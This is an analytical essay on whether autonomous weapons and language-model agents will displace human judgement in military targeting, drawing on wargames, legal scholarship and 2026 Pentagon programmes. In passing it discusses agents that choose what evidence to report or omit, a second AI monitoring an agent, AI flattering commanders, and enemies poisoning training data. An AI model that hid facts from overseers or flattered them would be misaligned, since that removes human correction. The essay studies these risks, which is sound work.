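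Hill and Gerras think that as the pace of battle rises, officers will lose control of how long they have to decide. This is convincing for a missile that will arrive in half a minute, but not for a list of buildings to bomb next week. An army could slow the production of targets, since people decide how many the software should propose and how important a target must be.

Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, two of their War College colleagues, drew nearly the opposite lesson from repeated wargames. In an interview for War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, they said that AI is good at control, which includes processing data and speeding up staff work, but cannot master command. They warned that machines may rush people into decisions that are tactically efficient but strategically disastrous.

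Wargames can mislead in either direction, depending on what their designers assume. In Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, a participant describes four futuristic games whose designers assumed that speed was valuable when they should have tested whether it was. Such games cannot show that the faster side wins.

In *Beyond Belief*, the final essay, Hill and Gerras also propose a test in which military AI would have to beat the best human experts in simulations of complex, uncertain battles. They would accept that the sceptics were right if it kept failing after what would probably be decades of work and hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it means that the "inevitable" superiority of machines is an assumption they want researchers to start from, not a result.

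### Heller and the soldier who does not exist

Heller is a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen and advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes. His case depends less on speed than on how badly people decide under fire. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics compare these weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and keeps fear and anger out of the decision.

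Heller takes an example from Human Rights Watch in which two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. The organisation argued that a person would understand the scene, while a machine might see two armed figures and someone running toward it. Heller concedes that a person has the advantage if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing that would clarify the situation. But he then describes a more realistic soldier, a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, recently saw a close friend die and has fighting all around him. Heller thinks this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake.

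Heller supports this with experiments in which people had to decide quickly whether to shoot a man holding either a gun or a harmless object. Participants needed less certainty that the man was armed before shooting if he was Black. American military cadets mistook tools for weapons more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Training may not help much, because experienced naval air-defence officers in one study showed the same biases as trainees. He also cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

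Machines do not get tired or frightened. Heller also thinks the law requires less of them than critics suppose. Whether a soldier may attack someone usually depends on outward signs, such as a uniform, raised hands or the delivery of ammunition to the front. Software is well suited to recognising these signs. A weapon with no instinct to save itself can also wait longer before it fires. Heller accepts that machines will struggle to judge whether harm to civilians is excessive, but he thinks soldiers do this badly too, and that more accurate weapons will leave less civilian harm to judge.

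Heller would therefore replace human control during an attack with "meaningful human certification", an idea he takes from Cummings. Before the mission, people choose a lawful target or class of targets and establish that the weapon can carry out the attack at least as well as soldiers could. They can do this when they are rested and have time. Heller believes that if such weapons did endanger fewer civilians, the law of war would require states to use them and so could speed the replacement of soldiers.

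Heller may be idealising the machine, as his opponents idealise the soldier. His evidence includes a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, and a commercial detector that recognised some types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Neither figure was measured on a battlefield, where the enemy is trying to fool the sensor.

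Such figures are also less reassuring when few people in view are armed. Suppose 20 people in a crowd of 1,000 carry rifles, and software correctly classifies both armed and unarmed people 95 per cent of the time. It will flag 19 of the people with rifles and 49 of those without. At 99 per cent accuracy, it will still flag about 10 unarmed people.

Certification also has drawbacks. The people who certify a weapon are calm partly because they are far from the events, and they cannot know who will be near a target when the weapon reaches it. Heller himself points out that civilians may move into a target area during the 15 minutes a cruise missile can spend in flight, and a loitering weapon may search for hours. A mistake in certified software is also present in every copy, unlike a tired soldier's mistake, which affects one incident.

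Heller's confidence varies. His abstract calls better compliance "only a matter of time", but in his conclusion he writes that the advantages of machines do not guarantee they will ever match soldiers, and a page later he calls their eventual superiority "highly likely". His evidence about people is enough to refute the claim that machines can never do better, but it does not show when they will, or that armies would choose weapons for that reason.

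### If one side removes the delay

According to the competitive argument, armies may adopt autonomous weapons even if none of them wants to. Suppose two armies have similar weapons, and each would rather both kept human approval than both dropped it. Approval takes time, so an army that drops it can fire first. Neither army can easily check whether the other has dropped it, because the difference may be a few lines of software that an engineer can change overnight. An article by Levi Maxey in The Cipher Brief describes how, because states distrust each other, some may develop fully autonomous weapons despite the risks, which forces others to follow.

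Hill and Gerras appeal to "simple game theory" here. They do not write out the game, but it is presumably the prisoner's dilemma. In the table, 4 is an army's best outcome and 1 is its worst. Army A's score comes first.

| | B keeps human approval | B removes it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A removes it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps human approval, A scores 4 by removing its own and 3 by keeping it. If B removes human approval, A scores 2 by removing its own and 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by removing approval whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept approval.

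Hill and Gerras add reasons to expect Russia and China to go ahead. Both have shrinking working-age populations, so machines could make up for missing recruits. Authoritarian rulers also fear coups, and autonomous weapons would make them less dependent on soldiers who might turn against them. Both countries fear American power too. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall accepted that people could supervise the AI, but thought they would lose if they tried to intervene.

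John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, called a similar future "hyperwar". In their 2018 article *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, they predicted that autonomous systems would soon do work that soldiers had done, from analysing intelligence to killing. A country's military strength would then depend less on its supply of fit recruits. Husain had a commercial interest in governments believing this.

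The argument depends on the 4 in the table, which is correct only if an army gains by removing human approval first. An automated force might shoot its own side, waste its weapons on decoys or start a wider war. If those harms outweighed the gain in speed, the 4 would drop below 3, and neither army would have a reason to remove approval first. Each would still remove it if the other did, so the outcome would depend on how much they trusted each other. Inspections and agreements could then help, whereas in the original game both sides would have an incentive to cheat.

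Goldfarb and Lindsay give a reason to expect serious drawbacks. They expect rivals to attack data and judgement, which AI makes more valuable, instead of racing to be faster. Rivals can poison training data, put out decoys, jam sensors or create disputes about what counts as a legitimate target. Speeding up a machine misled in these ways also speeds up its mistakes. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars with AI to be full of uncertainty and controversy rather than quick duels between robots. *Losing the Loop*, published in April 2026 by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that a decision loop running on unvalidated data can reinforce its own assumptions while appearing precise. The institute considers this a reason to keep people engaged.

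This reply is persuasive for attacks in cluttered places against an enemy who can hide. It is weaker for missile defence, where the task is clear and a delay of a few seconds can be fatal. A person who sees only the same corrupted data as the machine is also a poor safeguard. They need another source of information, and time to consult it, to catch the error.

Even people who expect combat at machine speed may not expect machines to replace humans. Air University Press' *Human, Machine, War* (2025) predicts that robotic systems will soon fight each other at machine speed, but its central claim is that success depends on combining minds with technology.

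### What Chinese writers expect

This argument depends a great deal on whether China is preparing to remove people from the decision, and the evidence is mixed. Elsa Kania wrote in a 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) anticipated a "singularity" on the battlefield, when human thought could no longer keep up with the pace of combat. She thought the PLA might be less averse to taking people out of the loop to gain an advantage, although it was probably also worried about keeping control of the machines.

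Masafumi Iida (2020), of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, found a more limited forecast in the PLA's debate about "intelligentised" war. Chinese military writers expected unmanned systems to do most of the fighting at the front. People would move to the rear to decide strategy and direct campaigns. AI and commanders would make decisions together, each making up for the other's weaknesses.

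The Beijing scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) also expected AI to speed up the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and to favour decentralised networks in battle. But they described current AI as essentially a tool that processes data according to explicit rules, and did not think it would upset nuclear deterrence.

Recent official statements are more cautious. On December 31, 2024, the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, endorsed a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". It said commanders should make the final decisions, partly because machines cannot reflect on their actions or take responsibility for them, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). *PLA Daily* has also warned that AI may flatter commanders by confirming what they already believe, the South China Morning Post reported. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang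 Bin, criticised giving algorithms power over life and death, in remarks that Tencent News published. He was answering a question about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, so he had a diplomatic reason to say this.

Public statements reveal little about what the PLA is building, but it has a particular reason to rely on machines. According to FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), its officers lack combat experience, and it uses AI-driven wargames and predictive models as a substitute. These sources do not show that China has decided to remove people from the decision. The competitive argument can hold even if China has not, as long as American planners believe it has.

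### How much of the decision these forecasts cover

Heller predicts that no person will pick the individual target or act at the moment of firing, but he denies that machines will set the aims, rules and limits. In his view, an autonomous weapon does not decide anything, because it carries out targeting rules that people gave it. His forecast is therefore compatible with Goldfarb and Lindsay's point that a machine can apply one human judgement to thousands of cases.

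Hill and Gerras also predict that machines will choose targets and fire without approval. They go further than Heller because their definition of empowered AI covers high-stakes decisions in general, and they imagine a machine weighing risks to human life, perhaps more compassionately than an officer would. But they expect governments to commission, test and negotiate limits on these systems, and they do not describe a machine choosing whom to fight. Allen and Husain predict that machines will take over the killing, and the PLA thinkers Kania describes expect combat to become too fast for human thought, but neither forecast requires machines to choose a war's aims.

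A few writers come closer to describing full replacement. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson (2023) sees AI taking more responsibility for tactical and even strategic decisions as people move from being in the loop to being on the loop. An article in War on the Rocks considers commanders who carry out an AI system's "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies". These commanders might have chosen the war's goal, but they could not tell whether the plan still served it. The article treats this as a problem of trust that armies have to solve, not as a certain outcome.

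The British scholar Anthony King expects AI to play no significant part in grand strategy, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of his *AI, Automation, and War*. He thinks the technology entrepreneurs on whom armed forces now depend are gaining influence over strategy instead.

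## The case that people stay in place but stop deciding

The two forecasts above disagree about how much of an attack people will hand to machines, but some researchers think an army can lose human judgement without formally handing over any of it. They predict that a person will still approve every strike, but software will determine what that person sees, in what order, and how long they have to respond.

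Ingvild Bode, who studies military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, calls the result "nominal human control". At a UN meeting in June 2026, Bode (2026) described people who appear to perform important legal and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. On paper, an army with nominal human control looks the same as one that delegates a few functions and leaves the judgements to people.

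### Cognitive offloading

People routinely offload mental work onto tools, for example by storing numbers in a phone. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Kahn (2025) places AI in a long line of military tools that encourage such offloading. The Norden bombsight of the Second World War calculated when to release a bomb. In Vietnam, crews marked a target with a laser and the bomb steered toward the spot. From the late 1990s, crews only had to enter coordinates. With the target-recognition software now in development, operators define a set of targets and an area, and the weapon looks for a match.

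The bombsight, the laser and the coordinates helped people hit targets they had already chosen, whereas target recognition takes over part of the choosing.

Kahn thinks offloading work to machines often improves results. During catapult launches from aircraft carriers, the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep both hands off the control stick, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible but should "attempt to remain out of the loop". Kahn worries that people also offload work they should keep, and rely on a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. She argues that a human in the loop therefore creates a "false sense of security".

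The catapult is an easy case because everyone agrees on what a good launch is, and the pilot learns within seconds whether the computer's launch was good. But an officer who lets software check whether a building is a barracks may never find out if the software mistook a family home for one.

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a problem that would remain even if better training made officers rely less on the software. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes it from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software has filtered out the other targets, so the commander can doubt the one on the screen but cannot choose a different one.

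Talbert saw something similar in a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI system was searching hotel camera footage for a person who had lowered their head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The system ranked the footage of them leaving below more confident matches from elsewhere. After another sensor suggested that the person had left the building, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised them by their uneven walk. One anecdote is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the analyst needed both a second source of information and access to the raw footage to correct the error.

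### Agents that assemble the picture

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) extends the argument to agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such an agent combines a language model with a memory and tools such as databases, search and sensors. It takes an instruction in ordinary language, then plans the steps, carries them out and checks the results, repeating this cycle until it reaches the goal.

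Davidovic is most concerned with data fusion, which means combining reports from many sources into one picture of the battlefield. Anduril's Lattice platform already does this, although she found no public evidence that it relies on a language-model agent. In older systems, engineers must specify in advance what triggers an alert, such as a vehicle crossing a perimeter. A language-model agent can work more of this out during the mission. If radar measures a truck at 45 mph and a camera tracker measures it at 38, the agent can infer that both are following the same truck from different angles and with different delays, even if nobody has written a rule for that pair of sensors.

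In her main example, a commander tells the agent that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks it to find the right one. The agent searches all the sensor data and finds that three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing. It then names the most likely truck and explains its reasoning. Older systems could not do this unless somebody had anticipated the request.

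In April 2026, Davidovic thought it was unclear how far armies had got with such agents. The United States is moving quickly, and the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents at every stage from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but it does not show how long anyone spent checking each one.

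Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, which drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maven puts a yellow box around each possible target in live video, and the user can compare ways to strike it on the same screen.

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and offer commanders options "within seconds". Officials promised in the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the system would not select or strike targets autonomously. But Davidovic's argument is about what the agents do before a target is selected, when they identify a development and draw up the options.

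Outsiders can't yet tell how closely people check that work. A Pentagon official outside the programme acknowledged that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network.

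### How each feature moves judgement

Davidovic names four features that make these agents useful: initiative, interpretation, goal-directedness and dynamic memory. She argues that each also takes authority away from people. This includes the authority to form the beliefs on which an attack rests and to make morally and legally important choices.

An agent with initiative can send another drone or consult a different sensor without asking the operator. It also decides when to ask for human input, whereas in older systems engineers set that point in advance. In the hostage case, the agent therefore decides how much evidence it needs before it reports a truck.

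Interpretation lets the agent draw conclusions from messy and conflicting material. If a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports a "small convoy" and an intercepted message mentions fuel for a different number of trucks, the agent may treat the mismatch itself as a clue. The same ability lets it treat a patch of blue as evidence about a hostage. The commander sees the conclusion but may not be able to work out how the model reached it. Written rules don't fully solve this. Engineers can tell the agent to consult a person whenever an identification is doubtful, but the language model still interprets "doubtful".

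Because the agent is goal-directed, it breaks an instruction into smaller goals and reorders them as circumstances change. If told to maintain air superiority over an area, it might set itself the goals of monitoring the area, identifying threats and intercepting them, then reorder these goals when a new aircraft appears on radar. An essay from the Hoover Institution describes a similar agent as a way to remove the "slow humans" who hold up an attack. Each smaller goal depends on a guess about what the commander wanted. An agent looking for the hostage might stop following trucks that leave the area, even though the commander would have wanted it to continue.

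An agent with dynamic memory uses past observations and decisions to assess new ones. If shade from trees once changed how an enemy vehicle's colour looked, the agent may accept a weaker colour match next time. It can therefore treat two scenes differently even though they look the same to the operator, who cannot easily tell whether the agent used extra information or made a mistake.

The argument holds even if the agent is right. Officers would have even less reason to check a more accurate agent's work, so improving the AI would not solve the problem. Better AI might make attacks safer, but Davidovic notes that people also want human judgement for other reasons, such as being able to hold someone responsible.

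### Does a final human decision solve the problem?

Davidovic's standard, which she considers modest, is that human judgement must be a meaningful part of the explanation for why an attack hit one target and not another. She argues that using agents to fuse data fails this standard, because the choice of target depends so heavily on which data people see. She then considers three objections.

One argument is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that people need not decide at every step, but she thinks an agent that keeps revising its goals and memory can move so far from its designers' intentions that those intentions no longer explain what it does.

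Another is that people can supervise the agent while it works. She takes this more seriously, but no person could follow so much processing in real time. A second AI system would have to monitor the agent, and its human supervisors would judge whether the monitor worked, not whether the truck was a proper target.

The most obvious objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who relies on evidence from a police officer. The officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor files the charges in good faith. We would look first at what the officer left out to explain why an innocent person faced trial. In her summary of the paper, Davidovic asks what the final approval of a strike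 authorises if an agent has chosen what to report and what to leave out.

The comparison is persuasive about missing facts, but it also applies to armies without AI. Generals have always approved attacks from reports that their staff selected and summarised. The important difference is that a staff officer can explain why a fact was left out, and may be punished for hiding it. When an AI agent selects the facts, perhaps nobody in the organisation has judged whether the missing one mattered. The loss is therefore clearest for the organisation as a whole, since the general may never have seen the raw evidence anyway.

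Davidovic also overstates her case when she calls the human presence in this part of the process ineffectual "in almost any sense". The commander's request to find a hostage still explains why the agent was examining trucks. Her argument is much stronger when applied to the agent's choice of a particular truck.

She considers two responses for governments. They could ban language-model agents from data fusion and battle management, which would follow from her argument, but she considers a ban unrealistic because armies and companies are already building, testing and selling these systems. She therefore recommends four reforms:

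- Stop treating human control as the main safeguard in places where it cannot work.
- Develop new ways to test the agents, including together with the people who will use them.
- Require stronger technical oversight, including some controls that the language model does not interpret.
- Limit how far human judgement may be from the outcome, and train people for the judgements they will really be making.

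The proposal for fixed controls weakens her case that the problem probably cannot be solved. Engineers could, for example, require an agent to show the commander every truck it considered, along with the original footage. That would give the commander back some of the choice, at least when there are few enough trucks to review.

### What remains for the person who approves

Even without language-model agents, an army may delegate so many small tasks to software that people have little left to decide. In their INSS article on losing the loop, Annett and Giordano describe people turning from decision-makers into supervisors as software takes over filtering and ranking.

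Suppose software watches 1,000 vehicles on the roads behind a front line, and an officer must approve each strike. The army delegates four functions, one after another:

| Function delegated | What the software settles | What the officer can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | What type each of the 1,000 vehicles is | Which of them to investigate or attack |
| Filtering | Which 900 to discard as probably civilian | Which of the other 100 to attack |
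| Ranking | Which 20 to show, given the time available | Whether to attack each of the 20 |
| Timing | When each truck appears, with 60 seconds to respond | Whether anything visible is a reason to refuse |

By the end, the officer has only a veto. This still matters, because she can refuse a strike if she sees a bus beside the truck. But she cannot choose the truck ranked 21st, even if it is on an empty road. If she sees the trucks one at a time, she also cannot compare them to find the one that endangers civilians least, as the duty of precaution may require. And her veto is of little use if the software has left out the fact that would have made her refuse.

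An army that thinks it has delegated only prediction may have delegated judgement too, because software cannot rank 100 trucks by priority without some measure of what destroying each one is worth. This is a problem for Goldfarb and Lindsay's forecast that easier prediction will make human judgement more valuable, since human judgement could be very valuable in that situation and still be missing.

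### When delegated functions add up to replacement

The number of functions a machine performs does not settle whether it has replaced the person. The C-RAM handles sensing, filtering, ranking and timing, but the decision to stop incoming rounds rarely needs reconsidering for a particular round.

Trucks are different because their value as targets and the danger to civilians vary from case to case. Delegation replaces human judgement when an attack needs a fresh judgement and nobody can make it. This could be because the officer has no time, because all her information comes from the same software, or because nobody set the criteria by which the software discarded the alternatives.

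Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle, such as identifying a type of vehicle, has a right answer that more data can help find. A mystery, such as what an enemy commander intends, may remain uncertain however much data an army collects. Leaving puzzles to machines takes little judgement away from people, provided someone can check the answers. But an officer who accepts a machine's answer to a mystery may not realise that the question still required judgement.

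*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) instead distinguishes between tasks, suggesting that software for processing intelligence need not replace human judgement about strikes, while software that recommends targets may let people offload the choice of who lives or dies. Davidovic would object that intelligence processing often determines the target. Whether people still exercise judgement depends largely on whether they can recover what the software set aside, as the analyst in Talbert's exercise did.

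Even in the worst of these cases, people would still have chosen the enemy, started the campaign and told the software what to look for, so the software would not have fully replaced human decision-making. Agents that interpret broad goals could reduce this remaining role, but the evidence so far does not show them choosing the aims of a war.

### Judgement exercised beforehand

Some writers accept that last-minute approval is often empty and conclude that people should exercise judgement earlier. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues this in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. They look for clues in how each van moves and when it appears. Santoro argues that if these clues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can put them into a model. If the situation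 is too unusual for the model, he says, a stressed soldier with the same information is unlikely to do better.

Any system for finding vans that carry explosives must balance missed threats against attacks on harmless people. Suppose five of 100 white vans carry explosives. On a strict setting, the system attacks three of the five and no others. On a looser setting, it attacks all five and four harmless vans. Santoro thinks commanders and political leaders should choose between such settings in advance, because soldiers under pressure will choose inconsistently. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing instead of second-guessing each strike.

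This answer works well for software that applies a fixed setting to situations its designers foresaw. It is less convincing for Davidovic's agents, which can change during a mission how much evidence they require. *Synthesized Command & Control* proposes building the commander's intent and limits into such agents so that both apply continuously, but a language model might still have to interpret that intent.

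In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that offloading can even protect judgement, because people have only a limited supply of it. They describe a commander who can handle the forces now gathering against her, but not a second front or sabotage behind her lines as well. She might let an autonomous system deal with incoming missiles and drones so that she can think properly about everything else.

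Wood and Rebera argue that a commander should first decide whether to use an opaque system at all, and that the default answer should be no. If she does use one that she understands poorly, she should restrict where and for how long it operates. Their proposal relies heavily on her knowing her own limits, and exhaustion may impair that knowledge too. They accept that commanders who don't know their limits should not have access to these systems.

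Others would change how people and software work together. Talbert wants armies to specify when software must show alternative targets and competing explanations. He also wants the software to hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, and he would require whoever approves the strike to give a reason in one sentence. He admits that these measures take time and staff, and that people under pressure will find ways around them. Bode recommends that users compare the software's output with other sources and have a way to report problems to its designers. Kahn is fairly optimistic about such reforms because armies control how their members train and work more than most civilian organisations do.

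Whether these reforms work will depend partly on what armies do with the time that software saves. Pfaff cites the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people using AI did targeting work that had required a much larger staff during the Iraq war. He expects staff to spend less time compiling information and more time testing their interpretation of it. But commanders could also use the time to attack more targets, and then each target might get no more thought than before.

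## Whether machines can make the judgements that the law of war requires

An army can hand an attack to a machine only if the machine can satisfy the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, or a person has satisfied them in advance. Opponents of autonomous weapons long argued that machines would probably never be able to satisfy these rules. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sets out their reasons in detail. AI has improved greatly since then, so some of these reasons need checking again.

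### Telling a radar from a surrendering soldier

Distinction is easiest for a machine when the target is military by nature and emits a signal that few civilian objects produce. An air-defence radar transmits at particular frequencies, and a weapon like the Harpy can compare the signals it receives with a stored list and fly toward a match. It can do this without assessing what the radar's crew intend. If the radar is on a hospital roof, the weapon has still identified it correctly, and the difficulty is then whether the attack would be proportionate.

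To identify a tank, software has to find its shape in an image, from any angle and perhaps under a camouflage net, and tell it apart from a wreck, a decoy or a friendly tank. But engineers can collect thousands of pictures of tanks and label each one correctly.

Surrender is much harder for a machine to recognise. Additional Protocol I protects an enemy who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. A machine would have to detect that he has dropped his rifle, interpret his raised hands, and keep checking that he isn't reaching for another weapon. The law also protects a badly wounded man lying still in a trench, but from above he can look identical to one who is waiting to fire.

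Human Rights Watch argued that distinction requires people to gauge intention from clues like tone of voice, facial expression and body language. It thought people could do this because they identify with other people, whereas machines "must be programmed in advance". That description is out of date. Engineers train language models on massive datasets instead of writing a rule for each case, and the models can carry out tasks without continuous direction, as Judge Rita Lin explained in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (N.D. Cal. 2026). Current systems can describe a scene that nobody anticipated and suggest what the people in it are doing.

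The argument about subtle clues also applies only when the human is close by. A pilot watching through a drone's camera can't hear the soldier's voice either. Heller argues that the law mostly requires soldiers to read outward signs anyway. The machine's remaining disadvantage is probably a lack of examples to learn from, since an army may have vast amounts of footage of enemy soldiers fighting but very little of them surrendering to a drone.

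### A proportionality case with numbers

Suppose an enemy rocket launcher is parked beside a village workshop at noon. Intelligence officers expect it to fire on a nearby base at dawn and kill ten soldiers. The army could bomb it now, with a 90 per cent chance of destroying it. There is a 30 per cent chance that ten people are in the workshop, in which case the bomb would kill them all.

- Expected civilian deaths: 0.3 × 10 = 3
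- Expected soldiers saved: 0.9 × 10 = 9

A machine could in principle produce all of these numbers, and better data, such as camera footage showing that the workshop is empty, would improve them. But data of this kind cannot determine whether three expected civilian deaths are excessive for nine soldiers' lives.

To answer that, the machine needs an exchange rate, *r*, which is the largest number of expected civilian deaths that is acceptable for each soldier saved. The attack is acceptable only if 3 is no more than 9*r*, so *r* must be at least one third. Two commanders with the same intelligence and the same predictions could still reach different decisions, because one who sets *r* at one half would accept up to 4.5 deaths and attack, while one who sets it at one fifth would accept only 1.8 and refuse.

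The law does not supply *r*, and many lawyers would object to reducing the rule to a ratio. Military advantage includes much more than soldiers' lives. If the launcher threatened a bridge instead, somebody would have to judge how much the bridge mattered to the campaign. The calculation also treats a 30 per cent chance of ten deaths as equal to three certain deaths, which is another value judgement.

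Software that estimated *r* from past approvals would learn what earlier commanders tolerated, even if they tolerated too much. A language model might give a confident answer without anyone supplying *r*, but the army would then be applying a value that none of its officers had chosen. Such models can also reflect "skewed or mistaken judgments embedded in their training data", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

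The usual legal test is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack. Human Rights Watch doubted that a machine could meet this test, partly because programmers cannot foresee every situation and partly because proportionality is a qualitative judgement. It also quoted two opponents of a ban who accepted that proportionality is partly "an ethical issue of attaching weights to the variables at stake". Both sides therefore agreed that someone must supply the weights, but they disagreed about whether a person can do so in advance.

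A person can often judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful, if the situation stays the same. But if the soldiers leave the base at three o'clock, destroying the launcher gains much less, and an attack that was lawful at noon may be unlawful at four. A weapon that still relies on the noon estimate will attack anyway. Human Rights Watch concluded that a decision to deploy a weapon is not equivalent to a decision to attack. This objection is strong for a weapon that searches for hours but weak for one that arrives in two minutes.

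### Precautions before and during the attack

The army in the example could also wait until night, when the chance that ten people are in the workshop falls to 2 per cent. But there is a 40 per cent chance that the launcher will have driven away by then.

| | Attack at noon | Wait until night |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian deaths | 3 | 0.2 |
| Expected soldiers saved | 9 | 5.4 |

On average, waiting would spare 2.8 civilians but lose 3.6 soldiers. Attackers must take every feasible precaution, but what is feasible depends partly on military considerations, so the rule does not settle whether they have to wait. To decide, the machine again needs a value for soldiers' lives relative to civilians' lives, which the rule does not supply.

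A machine may do better than a human staff at other precautions. It could compare dozens of combinations of warhead, angle and time of day in the minutes available, and find one that endangers fewer people. It could also watch the target until the moment of impact without getting tired.

Verifying the target is more difficult, because the machine has to detect when its information is insufficient. Software often attaches a confidence score to each identification. A score of 95 per cent is useful only if about 95 in 100 identifications with that score are correct. In unfamiliar conditions, accuracy can fall while the scores stay high, and the machine then has no signal that it should check again or request help.

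Calling off an attack raises a similar problem. Engineers can train a drone to turn away if a bus pulls up beside the target truck, but they can't list everything else that should stop it, such as villagers using a door as a stretcher to carry a wounded neighbour. A more general AI system might understand that scene, but it would have to do so within seconds, from a moving camera, and perhaps on a small computer inside the drone.

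### How well software recognises targets now

Armed forces seldom publish their software's accuracy, so outsiders cannot give a reliable overall figure for 2026. According to *Stop Saying "AI"*, vision models can pick out weapons, soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds, and other models analyse sound, heat, vibrations and radar. But because so much is classified, Wood and his co-authors had to rely partly on educated guesswork. They add that journalists often uncritically repeat the marketing of Palantir, which makes Maven.

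Their example of Clearview AI illustrates how little a large dataset reveals about performance. The company offered Ukraine a face-recognition system and claimed to have 10 billion images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. The system's overall reliability is still unclear.

An average score can also hide the failures that matter most. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 images, 900 show tanks in summer and 100 show tanks in snow. Software that identifies 98 per cent of the summer tanks and 60 per cent of the winter ones scores 94.2 per cent overall. An army that bought it on the basis of that score would miss four tanks in ten when fighting in snow. Boulanin and Verbruggen found this weakness in bad weather and cluttered surroundings in 2017, and it can affect any system that learns from examples.

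The enemy will also try to create conditions that the software was not trained for. Soldiers can cover a tank with branches, weld a cage onto it, or put a cheap decoy in the next field. A trick that fools one copy of the software will probably fool every other copy until engineers retrain it.

The rules on surrender make deception harder to deal with. If a weapon spares everyone who raises their hands, enemy soldiers can raise their hands until it has flown past and then resume fighting. If engineers make it require stronger evidence of surrender, it will kill some people who really are surrendering. No setting avoids both errors, so somebody has to choose between them.

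Showing that a weapon rarely makes a particular mistake takes many trials. If it makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show that it attacks fewer than one in 1,000 surrendering soldiers, they would therefore need about 3,000 realistic surrenders without a mistake. If a surrender occurred in only one of every 200 engagements, ordinary exercises would have to include 600,000 engagements to produce that many. Testers can stage surrenders instead, but they can stage only the kinds they think of. They may also have to repeat the tests after engineers change the software.

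In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would address part of this problem. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that it would require the Pentagon's testing office to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon would also have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But the administration's budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two thirds, and the draft may not become law.

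The most capable AI models' success in mathematics or programming is weak evidence that a drone will recognise a stretcher. Small drones generally run much simpler software, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any such model inside an autonomous weapon as of April 2026.

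### Which of the old reasons still hold

Several common reasons for thinking that autonomous weapons are unlikely to fully replace human decision-making were claims about what machines could do. Other reasons concern who has the authority to decide and who is accountable for the result, and better software would not remove those concerns.

| Old reason | Kind | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
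| Machines can only follow rules written in advance | Capability | No longer true |
| Machines cannot interpret human behaviour | Capability | Too strong, but reliability in combat remains unproven |
| Machines cannot estimate military advantage | Capability | They can produce estimates, but wars offer few chances to check them |
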